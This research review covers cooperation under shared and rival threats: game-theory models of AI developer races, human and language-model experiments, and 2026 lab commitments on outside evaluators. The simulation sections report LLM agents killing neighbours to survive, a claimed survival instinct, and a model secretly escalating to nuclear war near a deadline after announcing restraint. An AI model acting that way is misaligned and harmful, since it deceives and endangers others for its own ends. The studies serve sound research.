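Fear can cause defection even among players who have nothing to gain by exploiting each other. Suppose T is only 2, R is 3 and P is 1, so Alder and Birch each prefer mutual testing to getting ahead. In a single round with S at 0, Alder should test if it thinks Birch is at least 50 per cent likely to test. With S at −20, Alder needs to be more than 95 per cent sure that Birch will test.

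Suppose that 4 per cent of companies in Birch's position would exploit a cautious rival. Alder is then 96 per cent sure that Birch won't, which is enough for Alder to keep testing. But Birch has the same worry about Alder. If Alder thinks that 4 per cent of the well-meaning companies will skip their tests out of fear, its confidence drops to 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92 per cent. That is too low, so Alder skips its own tests. Birch sees that Alder has stopped testing but can't tell whether it did so out of fear or ambition.

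International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes for its own safety look like aggression to the other. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the political scientist Robert Jervis showed in 1976 how biases in reading an opponent's intentions often produce spirals of hostility from harmless beginnings. A bias that lowers Alder's confidence by a few points can be enough to start one, because the required confidence is so high. The opposite bias, always assuming the best of rivals, would keep a company from starting a spiral, but the 4 per cent would ruin it.

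### People facing a shared loss

Experimenters can't threaten participants with ruin, but they can put a whole group's money at risk, as Milinski and colleagues did in 2008 with the collective-risk game. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the rules. Six people each receive 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, each person pays 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 euros, they keep whatever they haven't paid in. If it falls short, they lose all of that remaining money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

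A player who pays the fair share of 20 euros in a successful group keeps the other 20. A player who pays nothing, and so makes the group fail, keeps 40 euros if the loss doesn't happen. That is worth an average of 36 euros at 10 per cent risk, 20 at 50 per cent and 4 at 90 per cent. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) prove in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that reaching the target can be an equilibrium only if the risk is at least 50 per cent. Paying nothing is an equilibrium at any risk below 100 per cent.

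In the 2008 experiment, no group reached the target at 10 per cent risk and half did at 90 per cent, so people responded to a shared threat in the direction that theory predicts. But half of the groups at 90 per cent failed, even though success was worth about five times as much to each member as paying nothing and failing. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that most groups missed the target by a small margin, which is the worst possible result because their members had already paid nearly all the money needed to reach it.

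Talking seems to help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes another collective-risk experiment, in which groups did better when members could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. The messages made the more cooperative members more willing to keep paying when the fund had fallen behind, but didn't change the committed free riders.

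These games end after the tenth round, so they show how people respond to a threatened loss but not to the prospect of fewer future rounds.

### When nobody knows where the danger lies

The groups in that experiment knew exactly how much they needed to pay. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, laboratory groups can coordinate well when they know the danger point, but when they don't, coordination collapses and disaster becomes almost certain.

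A variation on the collective-risk game shows why. Suppose that missing the target means certain loss, and the target is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 120 euros. The group's chance of safety is then its total divided by 120. If the other five pay Y in total and one player pays x, that player can expect

(40 − x)(x + Y)/120.

A player's expected payoff is highest when they pay x = (40 − Y)/2, where Y is the total the others pay. If all six players reason this way, each pays 40/7, or about 5.70 euros. The fund then reaches 34 euros, and they lose everything 71 per cent of the time. The best plan for the group is still for each player to pay 20 euros, which would make them all safe.

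If the target is known to be 120 euros and a group would just have reached it, a player who holds back 1 euro causes the loss of everything. If the target is unknown, holding back 1 euro raises the danger by less than 1 percentage point. A known target keeps selfish players from cheating because it makes every player's contribution decisive. In *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) generalise this by analysing any curve on which risk falls as contributions rise, and find that the curve's shape strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible.

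In laboratory experiments, even an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold. But a vague warning that too little testing will end in disaster is much less effective at getting Alder and Birch to cooperate than a known minimum that both must meet. With only the warning, each can assume, usually correctly, that skipping one test will hardly matter.

### Language models in the same game

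Huynh and colleagues had five models play the collective-risk game in groups of six copies of the same model, at eleven levels of risk from zero to certainty. Their standard instructions stated the rules but no goal. Another version used neutral wording and told each model that only its own final payoff mattered. The table shows how many of its 40 units a player contributed on average.

| Model | No risk, standard instructions | No risk, own payoff only | 10% risk, own payoff only | 90% risk, own payoff only | Groups reaching the target, standard instructions |
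|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 | 100% |

Under the standard instructions, every model except Grok contributed about a fair share at every positive risk. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, though this could not benefit anyone. When told that only their own payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini stopped contributing at zero risk, but they still contributed as much to avoid a 10 per cent risk as a 90 per cent one. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a fair share at high risk.

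Strong risk aversion could explain why a player contributes 20 units to avoid a small chance of losing everything. It can't explain contributing when there is no risk, or after the group has already reached its target, as Grok did. The models hadn't simply misjudged the odds either, since in separate questions Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna usually identified the more profitable strategy at each risk level, but they contributed about the same amount regardless of the risk.

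Most groups that failed did so in the last round. Qwen typically contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing, so its groups nearly always missed a target they would have reached by repeating their previous move. Groups of six Gemini players always succeeded, but when a Qwen player replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups did. Groups of Claude players contributed slightly more than they needed to, so they could make up for what a Qwen player withheld.

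Within any one group, players who contribute less end up with more than those who contribute more, whether or not the group succeeds. When Huynh and colleagues simulated selection in a population of six, it favoured Qwen. At 90 per cent risk, the resulting groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for groups of models picked at random. In a population of 30, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini. Even a severe shared threat may therefore fail to protect cooperation when few players face it and they judge success by comparing themselves with one another.

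### Simulated societies in which agents can die

A few experiments threaten the agents themselves. In Masumori and Ikegami's *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents moved around a grid, used energy at every step and died when it ran out. They could share energy or kill a neighbour and take its energy. In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food on the grid.

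GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of these trials, and the two Gemini 2.5 models each attacked in 50 per cent. The two Claude models and the two GPT-4.1 models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 per cent of trials. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate dropped to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent.

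All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked five times without the extra sentence and once with it. A gap that large would appear about 8 per cent of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

Masumori and Ikegami's results don't fit well with their conclusions that training on human writing gives models a survival instinct and that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 never attacked, and the smaller of the two Gemini models attacked as often as the larger. Avoiding death and killing to delay it also seem to be separate tendencies. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly poison zone. Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in only a third of trials, yet it was the most generous model when food ran out.

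The two-agent test is also weak evidence about reciprocity, because an attack killed the victim and nobody could retaliate. With no food, both agents would soon die anyway. Defection is the better strategy in such a game, whatever the players' instincts. Models rarely attacked when doing so would only have reduced another agent's income. In one version of the Energy Society, Hansen and colleagues let agents cancel the reward for a job at a small loss to themselves. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times in all, and only when its goal was to maximise its own energy.

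In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested a threat that a group could manage together. Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round and starved when its savings ran out. In some runs, agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The laws could limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member.

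| Fishery | Sustainable catch (five agents need 35) | Nobody starves, without laws | Nobody starves, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Declining | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain under abundance is uncertain because it loses statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. In the fatal fishery, laws made almost no difference. The eventual catch of 28 units could feed only four agents, so the agents went from facing a shared threat to competing for survival. Agents often proposed expelling members, but across all three fisheries, fewer than 2 per cent of the proposals that named someone to expel passed.

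Adding a treasury of 100 units to the fishery game in which members could starve raised the share of runs where nobody starved to 27.5 per cent. In nearly all of those runs, the group kept all five members. The treasury could have covered a shortfall of seven units a round for the whole game, but someone still starved in most runs because the group had to agree on a law to share it out.

To test what influenced the votes, Rehm showed models a fixed law that would expel one agent and varied the circumstances. Models were more willing to sacrifice themselves for the group when the fishery couldn't feed everyone, accepting their own removal 34 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent under abundance. The wording had a larger effect than the danger. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised acceptance from 34 to 91 per cent, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5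 per cent.

### Nuclear crises and deadlines

The threats from rivals in Payne's simulations were more extreme. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and twelve had an announced deadline.

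| Model | Won–lost, open-ended games | Won–lost, deadline games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. Payne scored actions on a scale, hidden from the models, on which 450 meant using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. In one deadline game, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign just before the end, against an opponent that had learned to expect restraint. (An accident rule, which sometimes made actions more extreme than the player intended, turned this campaign into all-out war.)

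This looks like defection in a known last round, which only GPT-5 had shown in the games run by Pal and colleagues. But Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines can't be fully isolated, because they came with particular scenarios. GPT-5.2's peaks reached 1,000 in deadline games about the survival of a regime and in those about fear of a first strike, but were between 450 and 725 in a deadline contest over resources. The threat to survival may therefore account for part of the change. Half of the deadline games also ended more than two turns before the deadline, when players still had time to respond.

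The simulations are only indirect evidence about how cooperation breaks down, because one side's territorial gain was the other's loss and mutual restraint earned no reward like the 3 points that Alder and Birch earn by testing. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

The games show how much an escalation spiral depends on which models are playing. In a crisis over the credibility of an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns, whereas two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In two other games, Claude recognised the danger of a spiral, but it de-escalated in one and escalated sharply in the other. GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint than its opponents showed, which is the opposite of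 the mistake that drives a spiral, and it lost ground in open-ended games as a result.

### What role-play can show

When an agent "dies" in these experiments, the model stops receiving prompts about a character. The model may treat the threat as real within the game, as a cue to act out a familiar story, or as a puzzle. Single sentences in the prompt have large effects on behavior, which suggests that models switch easily between these readings. We therefore can't infer from a high attack rate in one simulation how often an AI system would attack if its own operation were at stake, let alone how a company would behave.

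The assigned characters also make the results harder to interpret. Payne told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and Gemini then described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool. Each model played both leaders and the differences between models persisted, so the roles alone don't explain them. The roles may still explain some of what the models had in common, such as the refusal to make concessions.

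As with scarcity, it is safer to compare the same model's play with and without the danger. This is possible with Rehm's votes and the risk levels in the collective-risk game, but not with the deadline games, where several things changed at once.

Models can also match human averages without playing as humans do, as in the repeated race. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that models in a repeated dilemma on a network reproduced the overall course of cooperation, but they often varied less than people did and followed different rules in responding to their neighbours. Such a simulation could leave out the few people who defect first, and in the collective-risk game a single defector was enough to make most groups of Gemini players fail.

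## Models of AI developers racing each other

In a race to build advanced AI, a careful company may lose to a reckless one, and the reckless one may cause a disaster. Researchers have built several models of how much safety companies would choose when facing both dangers.

### Skill, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety level wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that gives every team a payoff of 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its enmity, a number from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

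Suppose enmity is 1, Alder's skill is 2.5 and Birch's is 2.3, and both companies know this. If Alder chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 2, and Birch could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Birch would rather risk a disaster than lose, so Alder has to cut its precautions until Birch couldn't win even with none. Alder's safety level is then 0.2, with an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, Alder could keep its safety level as high as 0.4, because Birch would have to go below 0.2 to win, which would be no better for Birch than letting Alder win.

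Teams that know less about skill can be safer. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1, when each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's skill | 0% |
| Its own skill | 8% |
| Both teams' skill | 23% |

Cutting precautions always makes a team's own victory more dangerous, but it changes who wins only if the race is close. When teams don't know how close the race is, a close one is unlikely enough that both stay fully careful. If they learn that it is close, they can see that a small cut would decide it. Learning that they are far apart gives them no reason to cut, but they would have been fully careful anyway, so this doesn't offset the added danger in close races. Armstrong and colleagues call it surprising that information increases the risk.

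More teams and greater enmity can also increase the danger. If no team knows its own skill or its rivals', each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the top of the skill range and e is enmity. With μ at 4 and e at 1, teams choose the maximum of 1 when there are two of them, 0.8 when there are five and 0.4 when there are ten, so the chance of disaster rises from 0 to 20 to 60 per cent. Halving enmity among the ten teams lowers it to 20 per cent. Halving the skill range among the five teams raises it from 20 to 60 per cent, because taking more risk is more likely to decide the race when teams differ less in skill.

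The information in this model is about skill, so the result is a reason for caution about teams telling rivals their progress, but it doesn't count against letting them inspect each other's precautions. The teams race only once and choose their safety levels at the same time, so none can respond to what a rival has done.

### A race of many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race as a repeated game between two teams. The first team to complete W development steps wins a prize B, which the teams split if they finish together. In each round, a team chooses either Safe, which costs c and advances it one step, or Unsafe, which costs nothing and advances it s steps, where s is greater than 1. The teams also share a market income of b in each round, in proportion to their speed.

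With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, the payoffs for one round are:

| | Birch: Safe | Birch: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Alder: Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Alder: Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

Two teams that both choose Unsafe earn more in a round than two that both choose Safe, so the dilemma comes from the risk of a disaster at the end, which wipes out a team's payoffs. The probability of disaster is p for a team that always chooses Unsafe and p/2 for one that chooses it half the time. Unlike the private threat described earlier, this risk depends on the team's own moves.

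Suppose the race takes 100 steps, the prize is 10,000 and p is 60 per cent. The table shows a team's average payoff per round over the whole race.

| | Against always Safe | Against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Always Unsafe | 61 | 31 |

These averages form a prisoner's dilemma. Han and colleagues added a third strategy, conditionally Safe, which is the same as tit-for-tat. They then simulated a population of 100 players who tended to copy the more successful strategies.

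When the prize is large and the race short, only speed and the disaster probability matter. Two Safe teams do better than two Unsafe ones if

p > 1 − 1/s,

but Safe strategies spread only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 appears because a team may meet either kind of rival. Over one race against each, an Unsafe team wins one whole prize and shares another, for 1.5 prizes in total, while a Safe team gets half a prize. When s is 1.5, the two limits are 33 and 78 per cent. Between these limits, the teams would all do better if they were all Safe, but the population becomes Unsafe.

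Adding teams widens this range. With five teams, the upper limit rises to 94 per cent because it is more likely that at least one team is Unsafe and wins. The lower limit stays at 33 per cent.

Han and colleagues call the range below the lower limit the innovation zone, and warn that regulation there would make developers worse off. But the zone is this large only because the model averages payoffs per round. Unsafe teams finish in 67 rounds instead of 100, so the same prize is worth more per round. Averaging makes sense if a team can use the time it saves to start another race. If there is only one race and teams care about their total payoff, two Safe teams do better than two Unsafe teams at any disaster probability above about 0.7 per cent, and the dilemma extends from there to about 66 per cent.

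The comparison also leaves out harm to the public. Han and colleagues tested disasters that also wipe out some or all of a Safe rival's payoffs, and the limits for a short race stayed the same because a Safe team racing an Unsafe one has already lost the prize and has little else to lose. A disaster that hurt customers or bystanders would make Unsafe development worse for society without changing what the developers earn.

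### Why retaliation comes too late

Suppose Alder always chooses Unsafe and Birch is conditionally Safe. Alder gains half a step in the first round. From the second round, Birch also chooses Unsafe and both advance 1.5 steps a round, so Birch never catches up and Alder wins the whole prize. In the 100-step race, Birch's retaliation lowers Alder's average payoff, before accounting for the risk of disaster, from 152.4 points a round to 152.0. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, retaliation cuts a defector's payoff from 5 points a round to 1.

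A large prize acts much like a very high T, the payoff for defecting on a cooperator. With R at 3 and P at 1, grim trigger sustains cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 0.5 when T is 5, 0.96 when T is 50 and 0.996 when T is 500. When T is very high, players need to be almost certain of another round before the future losses from defecting outweigh the immediate gain.

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) point out that adding a conditional strategy doesn't make a short race safer, although such strategies usually promote cooperation in repeated games.

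Reciprocity matters more in a long race. If W is a million, a prize of 10,000 adds only 0.01 points a round, so the income from each round decides which strategy does best. Two Safe teams each earn 1 point a round and two Unsafe teams each earn 2(1 − p), so mutual Safe play is better when p is above 50 per cent. If nobody detects Unsafe development, always Safe does better than always Unsafe in the population only when p is above 64 per cent, but conditionally Safe does better than always Unsafe once p is above 25 per cent.

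Between 25 and 50 per cent, safety spreads even though developers would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that policy might need to encourage risk-taking in long races. But the 25 per cent figure depends on the basic model's odd assumption that a conditionally Safe team facing an Unsafe rival is exempt from disaster, even though it chooses Unsafe in every round after the first. When Han and colleagues let a disaster hit both teams, the limit rose to 50 per cent, where safety starts to benefit the developers.

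The length of the race also determines whether the risk of detection deters teams from being Unsafe. In the model, a team caught being Unsafe loses its income for that round, which is a serious penalty in a long race but a small one for a team about to win 10,000 points.

### People in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han used these one-round payoffs in an experiment with people, and their main analysis covered 338 participants. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which the chance of another round (δ) was 0.8, so the average length was nine rounds. The player who had advanced further won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of that player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

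Two players who always choose Safe each expect 9 × 1 + 50 = 59 points. Two who always choose Unsafe each expect (9 × 2 + 50) × (1 − cap), or 68 × (1 − cap). Mutual Safe play is therefore better only if the cap exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13 per cent.

| Cap on risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
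| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At the 10 per cent cap there is no dilemma, because both players do better if both always play Unsafe. Unsafe play in that group is therefore not a failure to cooperate.

At the two higher caps, a player who had to choose between always Safe and always Unsafe would do best by matching the other player. This resembles the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman see in the race to superintelligence. But players could also choose Unsafe just once, which is the greatest temptation. In a nine-round race with a 60 per cent cap, one Unsafe move against an always-Safe rival is enough to win by half a step, with a setback risk of only 6.7 per cent. The player expects about 103 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe.

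The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. The first was that participants would choose Unsafe less often at the 90 per cent cap than at the 60 per cent cap, but from the second round on they chose it 56 per cent of the time at both. The second was that people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict their moves.

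Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent cap after seeing these results, and the rate under that cap was 64 per cent. The difference was statistically significant in simple comparisons, but not in regressions that controlled for the pairings and participants' backgrounds. The groups were quite different, with South Africans making up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group.

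The other findings come from exploratory analyses. In one regression, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This could be retaliation or an attempt to keep up, but it could also partly reflect pairs in which both players were reckless from the start. In an analysis that allowed for general differences between pairs, the estimated effect was less than half as large as in the comparable regression and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

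The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant when the analysis included participants' first moves (p = 0.048) and not significant without them (p = 0.113). Participants who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

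Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the experiment. With strong selection, it predicts that conditionally Safe players take over at the 90 per cent cap and Unsafe play almost disappears. To fit what people did, they had to assume weak selection and a lot of random behaviour. The model can reproduce the broad pattern, but this is limited evidence that participants followed its strategies.

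### Penalties and rewards

Copying an Unsafe rival does not take away its lead, so Han and colleagues modelled responses that change a rival's speed. A Safe team could slow an Unsafe one by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it, though this would also slow the Safe team.

If each penalty is strong enough to bring both teams to a halt, neither wins the prize. With s at 1.5, Safe teams that punish then do better than Unsafe ones at any disaster probability above 33 per cent, rather than 78 per cent, which removes the dilemma. Weaker penalties remove part of it. In the model, penalties that slow the punishing team only a little but the punished team a lot also suppress Unsafe development when the risk is low and it benefits the developers.

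A Safe team can also reward a Safe rival by speeding it up, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. If a reward adds r to the rival's speed and takes k from the giver's, Safe teams that give rewards do better than Unsafe ones when

p > 1 − (1 + r − k)/(3s).

The limit falls from 78 to 44 per cent when s is 1.5, r is 3 and k is 1.5. Teams that give rewards remain rare because other Safe teams can accept this help without returning it. They still help safety spread because they can displace Unsafe teams before being displaced themselves by other Safe teams. Rewards also do not discourage beneficial risk-taking, so Han and colleagues consider them the better choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is.

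### Voluntary commitments

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, let two teams agree before the race that both will be Safe. Only a team that breaks the agreement faces a penalty. The model has five strategies:

- Sign, stay Safe and punish a partner that cheats.
- Sign and stay Safe, but leave the punishing to others.
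- Sign and then cheat.
- Refuse to sign and be Unsafe.
- Refuse to sign but be Safe anyway.

Honest signers play Safe only if the rival also signs, so a team can't exploit them by refusing. In the earlier example with a 60 per cent disaster probability, refusing leads to mutual Unsafe play and about 31 points a round, while an agreement that both teams keep is worth about 51, minus the cost of making it. Cheating would earn about 61 before any penalty, so the penalty must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. In the simulations, some teams signed and then cheated when penalties were inefficient.

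At low risk, the most common strategy was to refuse to sign and be Unsafe. Teams that signed and punished cheats did best at intermediate risk, and teams that were Safe without signing did best at high risk. Behaviour therefore adjusted to the level of risk without a regulator having to measure it. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the penalties.

Commitments may be harder in practice than in the model. Each team knows before the first round whether its rival has signed, and learns of any cheating in time to slow the cheater down. Each race also has only two teams. If Alder and Birch signed but Cedar refused, Alder and Birch would have to choose between honoring their agreement and keeping up with Cedar. Han and colleagues leave commitments among more than two teams to future work.

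### Networks, states and simulated developers

These models usually assume that any team can race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places teams on networks where each races only its neighbours. Arranging the teams in a regular grid hardly changed the results, but unsafe development became much less common on networks where a few teams had many connections and most had few.

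Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by focusing on its best-connected members. But their simulations had between 100 and 1,024 players, and each player was either always Safe or always Unsafe. A handful of companies that all compete directly with one another would be closer to the original model, which has no hubs to target.

Other models cover races between states. Fernández Domingos and Han cite work by Stafford and colleagues (2022), Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), Polborn (2025) and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) on how uncertainty, information and rivalry can lead to risky deployment or too little investment in safety. Agreements between states are especially hard to enforce. Han and colleagues give the example of treaties on climate change, timber and fisheries, where national sovereignty has made it hard to monitor compliance or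 punish violations. The version of the commitment model in which an institution imposes penalties may therefore describe companies under one government better than rival states.

Language models can also play the developers, as in the experiment by Pham and colleagues. The models differed so much in the same race that the choice of model could easily hide the effect of a rule or penalty. That race had no regulator. If a language model played that role, a researcher would need to vary the regulator and the developers separately to know which had changed the result.

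### Does the winner take all?

The main objection to these models is that real AI development may have no final prize. Several companies can sell similar systems at once, and, as Askell and colleagues note, a latecomer can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If so, a careful company that fell slightly behind would lose some customers rather than everything, and its rivals would still have to deal with it later.

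Han and colleagues' long race partly answers this objection, since it shows what happens when the prize matters less than regular income. A calculation for the 100-step race with a 60 per cent disaster probability shows that Conditionally Safe does better than always Unsafe, against an even mix of the two, only if the prize is below about 340 points. This is 3.4 points a round, slightly less than the market income of 4 that the two teams share. Whether reciprocity can work therefore depends on how the prize for finishing first compares with what companies earn during the race.

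But the winner doesn't have to take everything for a race to be dangerous. According to EA Forum's *AI race*, a reference article, the model by Armstrong and colleagues applies to any technology in which the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and can speed up by relaxing its precautions. Suppose the winner gets a share w of a single prize, the loser gets the rest, and other income is negligible. Two Safe companies would get half each. Against a Safe rival, an Unsafe company that wins can expect w(1 − p), so it gains from being Unsafe if

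w > 1/[2(1 − p)].

If p is 10 per cent, a winner's share of 56 per cent is enough to tempt a company to be reckless, but if p is 30 per cent, the share must be above 71 per cent. A modest advantage from being first can therefore encourage recklessness when the company's own risk is low.

Another reply is that companies act on what they expect. Han and colleagues argue that believing in a race can lead developers to cut corners whether or not the race is real. Unsafe development could therefore begin without a final prize, but the belief may not last if companies that come second keep doing well.

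Han and colleagues acknowledge that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform a broad range of intellectual tasks, would probably require solutions to several problems, each with its own race. If a company cheated in one race, the same rivals could retaliate in the next. This would restore some of the deterrent against cheating, unless winning an early race gave the company a decisive advantage in all the later ones.

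The prize also depends on rules that governments and companies can change. Han and colleagues contrast AI with vaccines, whose developers can't collect most of their profits until regulators approve the product as safe. AI developers can usually deploy a system and start earning at once. They also discuss the Windfall Clause, a proposal for companies to promise in advance to share extremely large profits with society. A safety test before release would make it harder for an Unsafe company to collect the prize, and a profit-sharing agreement would make the prize smaller.

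## How AI developers have responded to one another

When a company adopts a precaution soon after a rival does, it may be reciprocating or acting for its own reasons. It is reciprocating only if it would have acted differently had the rival not moved first. Nobody can observe what companies would have done in 2026 if their rivals had acted differently, but it helps to ask which company moved first, what that company gave up, whether its rivals could verify the move, and how they responded.

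### A condition and an endorsement

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must add as its models become more capable. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

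This makes Anthropic's restraint depend on its position in the race, whereas a tit-for-tat player's restraint depends on what the other player has done. If every company adopted the same rule, only a company well ahead would pause, so nobody would pause in a close race. Rivals would also struggle to tell whether Anthropic was following the rule, because they would need to know Anthropic's estimate of its lead.

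In July, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed a letter on pacing AI development. An endorsement commits a company to little, since it can keep its current speed until its rivals or governments agree to something.

### The September offer

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive made a more specific offer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's.
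- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, letting evaluators in, without waiting for anyone else. This meant losing some secrecy and risking embarrassing findings, but it did not require Anthropic to slow its training. The evaluators would also make it easier to check whether a company was keeping later promises.

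Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the same day. He called giving evaluators employee-like access a great idea and wrote "we will do the same", Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports. This is the clearest sign of reciprocity in the available evidence, because Altman referred directly to the commitment he was matching.

Other replies were weaker. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he didn't outline a policy. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its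 own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Amodei's offer may have changed the timing and wording of OpenAI's pledge more than the company's plans. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's essay appeared. A July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had prompted those talks.

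### What the two companies delivered

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, both companies had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, but Anthropic became more open as negotiations went on.

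OpenAI followed 32 days later, on 16 November, with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
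| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | If employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved make contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
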